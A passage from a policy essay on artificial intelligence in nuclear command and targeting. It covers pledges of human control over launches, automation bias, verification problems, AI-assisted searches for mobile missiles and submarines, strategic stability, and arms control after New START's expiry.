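In a January 2026 analysis, RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, summarises their reasons. Russia thought the nuclear states should discuss the matter among themselves first. The United States, France and Britain objected that the text ignored the benefits AI could bring to nuclear command systems, and China's reasoning was similar. Pakistan complained that the text left out the nuclear risks AI poses outside command systems. The Western objection is about keeping AI available for the work that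 precedes a decision, and none of these reasons is an argument for letting a machine launch.

A promise that a human will give the final order does not limit what AI does before it. AI could raise the alarm, interpret the enemy's intentions and rank the responses, and a president who then approved the first option on the list would still have kept the Biden–Xi promise. The 11 participants in Tao's experiment who launched after their reliable adviser told them to would also have kept it, since a person made every decision. The French and British wording is better because it mentions informing the decision, but neither government has defined "critical" or said what involvement a person must have.

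States can at least agree on the narrow promise to keep a human in control of launch decisions. Futter wrote that the nuclear states' reluctance to delegate left some scope for an agreement, and the two strongest rivals have since endorsed the principle, while no nuclear-armed state voted for the broader UN text. They give up little by making the promise because none of them appears to want a machine that launches by itself. That could change if a government came to fear for its leaders or its missiles, as the Soviet government did when it built the dead hand, and a promise made in calmer times might then help restrain it. But the promise addresses the less likely danger, since the evidence on automation bias concerns people who have full authority to refuse and do not use it.

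### What could be verified

Inspectors can count missiles and submarines because they are large and take years to build. But a state can copy or replace software in minutes, and no nuclear power is likely to open its command system to a rival to prove that a particular program is absent. Even an inspector who got in would struggle to judge whether officers weigh the output on their screens or approve it by habit.

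A limit on Poseidon would be easier to check if it applied to the weapon rather than its autonomy. Inspectors could count the torpedoes and the submarines built to carry them, much as they counted missiles under earlier treaties. A ban on all uncrewed nuclear torpedoes would therefore be more practical than a ban on "autonomous" ones. It would also be broader than Futter's proposal in one respect, because it would cover a torpedo that followed a fixed course.

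The UN General Assembly asks nuclear states to publish policies on human control of command systems and to tell other governments voluntarily how they carry them out. A state could, for example, publish a rule that an officer must record a judgement from the raw sensor data before seeing the AI's assessment. Outsiders could not confirm that anyone followed the rule, but the government could check by including simulated warnings in its drills. Some of these would have to simulate real attacks that the AI detected correctly, because an officer who rejected every warning would get a perfect score in drills with only false alarms.

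## Targeting hidden nuclear forces and the effect on strategic stability

Futter worries more about AI that hunts for hidden nuclear weapons than about AI that helps to launch them. Across several publications, he describes a route from better searching to greater danger:

1. Better sensors and faster AI analysis locate mobile missiles and submarines.
2. Conventional weapons become accurate enough to destroy these targets.
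3. The owner starts to doubt that enough of its weapons would survive an attack.
4. It builds more of them or keeps them at higher alert.
5. In a crisis, it may fire early rather than risk losing them.

Futter calls this only "conceivable" and says such advances "could be seen as" a major threat to deterrence. The last three steps depend on what the owner believes, and Futter thinks beliefs about where technology is heading will probably matter at least as much as the technical facts. Futter and Zala accept that a disarming strike using only non-nuclear weapons is not yet feasible and may never be, but they expect fear of one to shape policy. They quote Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary for most of the 1960s, who recalled choosing American forces to match Soviet ones that "might exist tomorrow".

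They consider a surprise attack in peacetime unlikely. The temptation to strike would be greatest during a war that already seemed likely to turn nuclear, when a leader could try to disarm the enemy without being the first to use a nuclear weapon.

### One launcher on the road

A calculation, which is not Futter's own, illustrates why faster analysis matters. Suppose a satellite photographs a missile launcher as it drives off at 50 km/h. If the launcher can go in any direction, then after *t* hours it is somewhere in a circle with an area of π(50*t*)² square kilometres.

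| Time since the photograph | Greatest distance travelled | Area where the launcher could be |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 4.2 km | About 55 square km |
| 20 minutes | 16.7 km | About 870 square km |
| 30 minutes | 25 km | About 1,960 square km |

The area a mobile launcher could have reached grows with the square of the time since it was spotted, so cutting the delay from 20 minutes to five reduces the area to a sixteenth. Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks AI is well suited to finding launchers. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, that the United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. Engineers could also train software on pictures of the launchers that China parades through Beijing.

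But AI shortens only the analysis. Someone must then send the location to a weapon, and the weapon must get there. With an intercontinental missile, the delay would be the one in the last row of the table even if the analysis were instant. A total delay of five minutes is possible only if the weapon is already nearby, perhaps on an aircraft or drone that has got past the enemy's air defences.

If a conventional warhead destroys a launcher only within 50 metres, the launcher can drive clear of the blast in less than four seconds. The attacker would have to catch it parked, track it until impact or use a weapon that homes in on it. Winter-Levy says most unclassified studies assume that the attacker bombards the whole area with nuclear warheads. The calculation therefore supports fears of an AI-assisted nuclear strike more than Futter and Zala's fear of a conventional one.

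It also leaves out many factors. Roads help the attacker, because a heavy launcher cannot drive everywhere in the circle. Most of the other factors help the launcher's owner. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official who gave the interview with Winter-Levy, mentioned tunnels, bridges, netting, decoys and short moves at night or under cloud.

The attacker also has to find every launcher at about the same time. If there are 100 launchers and it has an independent 99% chance of destroying each one, it has only a 37% chance of destroying them all. At 95% each, that chance falls below 1%. In practice the chances would not be independent, since a decoy that fooled the software once might fool it many times.

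### The dispute over hiding

The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press made the best-known case that nuclear forces are getting harder to hide, announcing a "new era of counterforce" in 2017. Futter summarises their argument as being that weapons are now so accurate and sensors so good that states struggle to protect or conceal their forces. He also cites *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) by the strategist Paul Bracken, which deals with AI directly.

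For the other side, Futter cites a reply to Lieber and Press by Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas, published under the heading "New era or new error?", and an article by John Gower, a retired British rear admiral, on why Britain's submarines will remain protected. Futter says the answer differs from state to state, but does not say who is right.

Submarines are harder to find because seawater blocks radar, only low-frequency sound travels far through it, and shipping is making the oceans noisier. Winter-Levy says nuclear submarines are so hard to detect that they sometimes collide. AI could look for faint patterns across data from sonar, magnetic detectors and satellite images of wakes. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Michael Horowitz describes Task Force Ocean, an American naval research project that tried to train software to track submarines better than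 people can.

Horowitz doubts that this will make the oceans transparent. Underwater drones are short of power and communicate poorly. Drawing partly on Gower, he argues that following even British and Chinese submarines, which must pass through known narrow waters, would take so many sensors that batteries and electronics would have to improve as well as AI. Submarine owners can also mislead trackers by playing recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Winter-Levy cites an estimate by the analyst Tom Stefanick that missile submarines will probably remain reliable for at least another 20 years.

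Submarines failed to stay hidden in at least one period, from the 1960s to the 1980s, when the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet ones. Soviet submarines were noisy and had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic. The Navy never tracked them well enough to be able to disarm the Soviet Union. American submarines did not have the same problem, since the United States has open ocean off both coasts.

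Mobile missiles look more vulnerable to AI-assisted searches than submarines do. Searches on land produce more images than analysts can study, and software can help with that, but at sea there is often very little signal to analyse. Russia and China, which keep some of their missiles on trucks, therefore have more reason to worry than Britain, whose whole nuclear force is at sea.

None of this has been measured. Horowitz says there is not yet enough evidence for an empirical judgement about AI and strategic stability, and navies keep their tracking records secret. He also concedes that the case for considering submarines and launchers safe assumes a certain pace of progress. To show how uncertain that pace is, he cites a 2017 survey in which the average AI researcher expected software to be able to do mathematical research in about 45 years. It took less than ten. *The Decoder* reported in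 May 2026 that an OpenAI model had disproved a geometric conjecture from 1946. Advances in mathematics do not improve the batteries of underwater drones, but it is no longer safe to assume that AI will progress slowly.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani take seriously the possibility that AI could improve faster than the owners of hidden weapons can adapt, which could open a period of vulnerability. A rival would notice a new network of ocean sensors, but it might not notice that the United States had become much better at analysing images it already had. This complicates Futter's point about belief, because a government that cannot see its rival's software may underestimate or overestimate the threat to its weapons, and the rival cannot easily reassure it.

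Successfully hiding weapons also creates risks. Winter-Levy points out that launchers have more accidents when they drive faster. A state that fears interference might also give junior commanders authority to launch. The later steps of Futter's route could therefore happen even if nobody learned to find the weapons.

### Horowitz on confidence and risk

Futter treats doubt about whether nuclear forces would survive an attack mainly as a result of new technology. Horowitz also sees it as a reason for states to risk using AI that is fast but unreliable. Horowitz thinks this may explain why senior American officials have sounded unenthusiastic about AI in core nuclear tasks, while Russia, which sees its conventional forces as weaker, has shown interest in uncrewed nuclear submarines and bombers. North Korea and perhaps Pakistan might be even more tempted to take that risk.

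Russia is an awkward example because it has one of the world's two largest nuclear arsenals, spread across silos, trucks, submarines and aircraft. Horowitz also offers a rival explanation, that autocrats distrust their soldiers and may prefer machines that cannot disobey. The Soviet dead hand fits his argument better. He leaves the question open until there is more evidence.

The two arguments can reinforce each other. If AI makes a government doubt that its missiles would survive, Horowitz's reasoning implies that the government has more incentive to automate its warning or response. That would make a mistake more likely and give its rival something new to fear. A government that wants its opponent to keep people in charge of launch decisions therefore has a self-interested reason not to threaten the opponent's submarines.

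Horowitz adds that overconfidence on the searching side is also a danger. Militaries tend to overrate new technologies, so one that believed its AI could detect everything might take risks in a crisis that the system's real abilities did not justify. He recommends confidence-building measures, including an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the American-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea. He also notes that the states least sure of their forces may be the least willing to sign pledges of human control.

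### Several technologies at once

Futter thinks the combined effect of new technologies matters more than any one of them. In the worst case he and Zala describe, AI-assisted sensors locate hidden nuclear weapons, conventional strikes and hacking destroy or disable most of them, and missile defences stop the rest.

A missile defence lets fewer missiles through if a first strike has already destroyed most of them. Suppose a state has 100 missiles and its enemy's defence stops 80% of those that arrive. If the state launched all 100, 20 would get through. If the enemy first destroyed 90 on the ground, only two would. The defence might stop an even larger share of the remaining ten, because Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect missile defences to cope with a few missiles but not with a large salvo.

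Whether two surviving weapons are enough to deter an attack is a political judgement. Winter-Levy says most academics think a small number of surviving weapons deters as well as a large one. American policy has long favoured "damage limitation", which treats the loss of two cities as very different from the loss of 20. On that view, AI could change a leader's calculations without finding every launcher.

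A combined attack also has more ways to fail. Every part must work at the same time, the attacker cannot rehearse it against the real targets, and decoys usually cost less than the interceptors they waste. A cautious attacker has to assume that something will go wrong. Futter can still be right that the combination frightens governments, even if the sceptics are right that nobody could rely on it, because a cautious government has to assume that every part of an attack on its nuclear forces will work.

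### Restraint or transformation

Futter insists that technology does not determine the outcome. In the Hiroshima paper, he describes two ways political decisions could make the future safer. The first is restraint, with states keeping nuclear deterrence but limiting whatever threatens it. They could cap the number of certain weapons, restrict where they deploy them, exchange data or give notice of exercises. He suggests bringing some hypersonic and long-range conventional missiles under New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian strategic weapons, and perhaps reviving limits on missile defence. Some measures could be informal, and some could exchange limits on one kind of weapon for limits on another.

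The second path is transformation, in which the same technologies help end reliance on nuclear weapons. Governments might reduce their nuclear forces because they see advanced conventional weapons as more usable. They might also decide that nuclear weapons are too vulnerable to be worth keeping, and states without them might not bother to acquire them. Moral and legal pressure would help, notably through the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, although no nuclear-armed state has signed it.

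Futter says the two approaches are not complementary, and he declines to choose between them in this paper. A year earlier, he and Zala had said restraint was possibly the best option.

Transformation is the less convincing of the two. It requires governments to respond to vulnerability by giving up nuclear weapons, but Futter himself describes Russia and China doing the opposite. Both have linked the modernisation and expansion of their nuclear forces to American missile defences and precision weapons. He also admits that the transition might not be peaceful and that a world without nuclear weapons might have just as many wars.

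AI is hard to limit because inspectors cannot count software. But software used to find hidden weapons depends on sensors for data and on missiles to strike what it finds, and states can limit both. They could agree to keep submarine-hunting drones out of certain patrol areas. This would fit Futter's proposal for rules on where states deploy weapons, and each side could watch for violations in its own area.

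### Competition and the end of New START

Competition may leave governments less choice than Futter suggests. Zatsepina (2026), in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, argues that fear of falling behind pushes the United States, Russia and China to develop military AI before their rivals do. Each sees its own programme as defensive and the others' as a threat. Russian leaders say the country must catch up in AI, much as Soviet leaders said it must in nuclear weapons. Zatsepina studied doctrine and public statements, and makes no claim about what AI Russia has put into its nuclear system.

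Futter and Zala accept much of this. They assume that states plan against what an adversary might build, and they call a unilateral American freeze logical but "extremely unlikely". Still, governments sometimes decline a useful weapon. Winter-Levy says the United States never put nuclear missiles on its roads because the public would not have tolerated it. Washington and Moscow also limited their missile defences by agreement from 1972 to 2002. That agreement covered radars and interceptors, which each side could see from space. A government that held back on AI analysis could not check whether its rival had done the same, so the pressure to compete is stronger than it was for missile defence.

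New START, which capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, expired in February 2026. Futter had hoped to build on it. Russia had suspended its participation in 2023, during the war in Ukraine, and Zatsepina, writing just before the treaty lapsed, saw no sign of a successor. Since no breakthrough in AI caused the treaty's end, it supports Futter's view that politics matters more than technology, but it counts against his hope that politics will produce restraint. He had already judged in 2022 that an arms race was the most likely future.

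His thesis is also hard to disprove, since almost any outcome can be called a political choice. A fairer test would be a case in which rival governments both wanted limits on AI-assisted targeting but failed to agree because neither could verify the other's compliance. No such case has occurred, because rival governments have not seriously tried to negotiate these limits.

The treaty's end also makes Futter's point about verification more important. Without inspections, each side relies more on its own satellites to count the other's missiles, and AI that helps count missiles also helps locate them for a strike. Counting can use month-old photographs, but a strike needs a location only minutes old. Governments could therefore exchange numbers and delayed images of their launchers without revealing where they are now. Both would still have to keep moving their launchers, because each could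 use AI to search live images from its own satellites.
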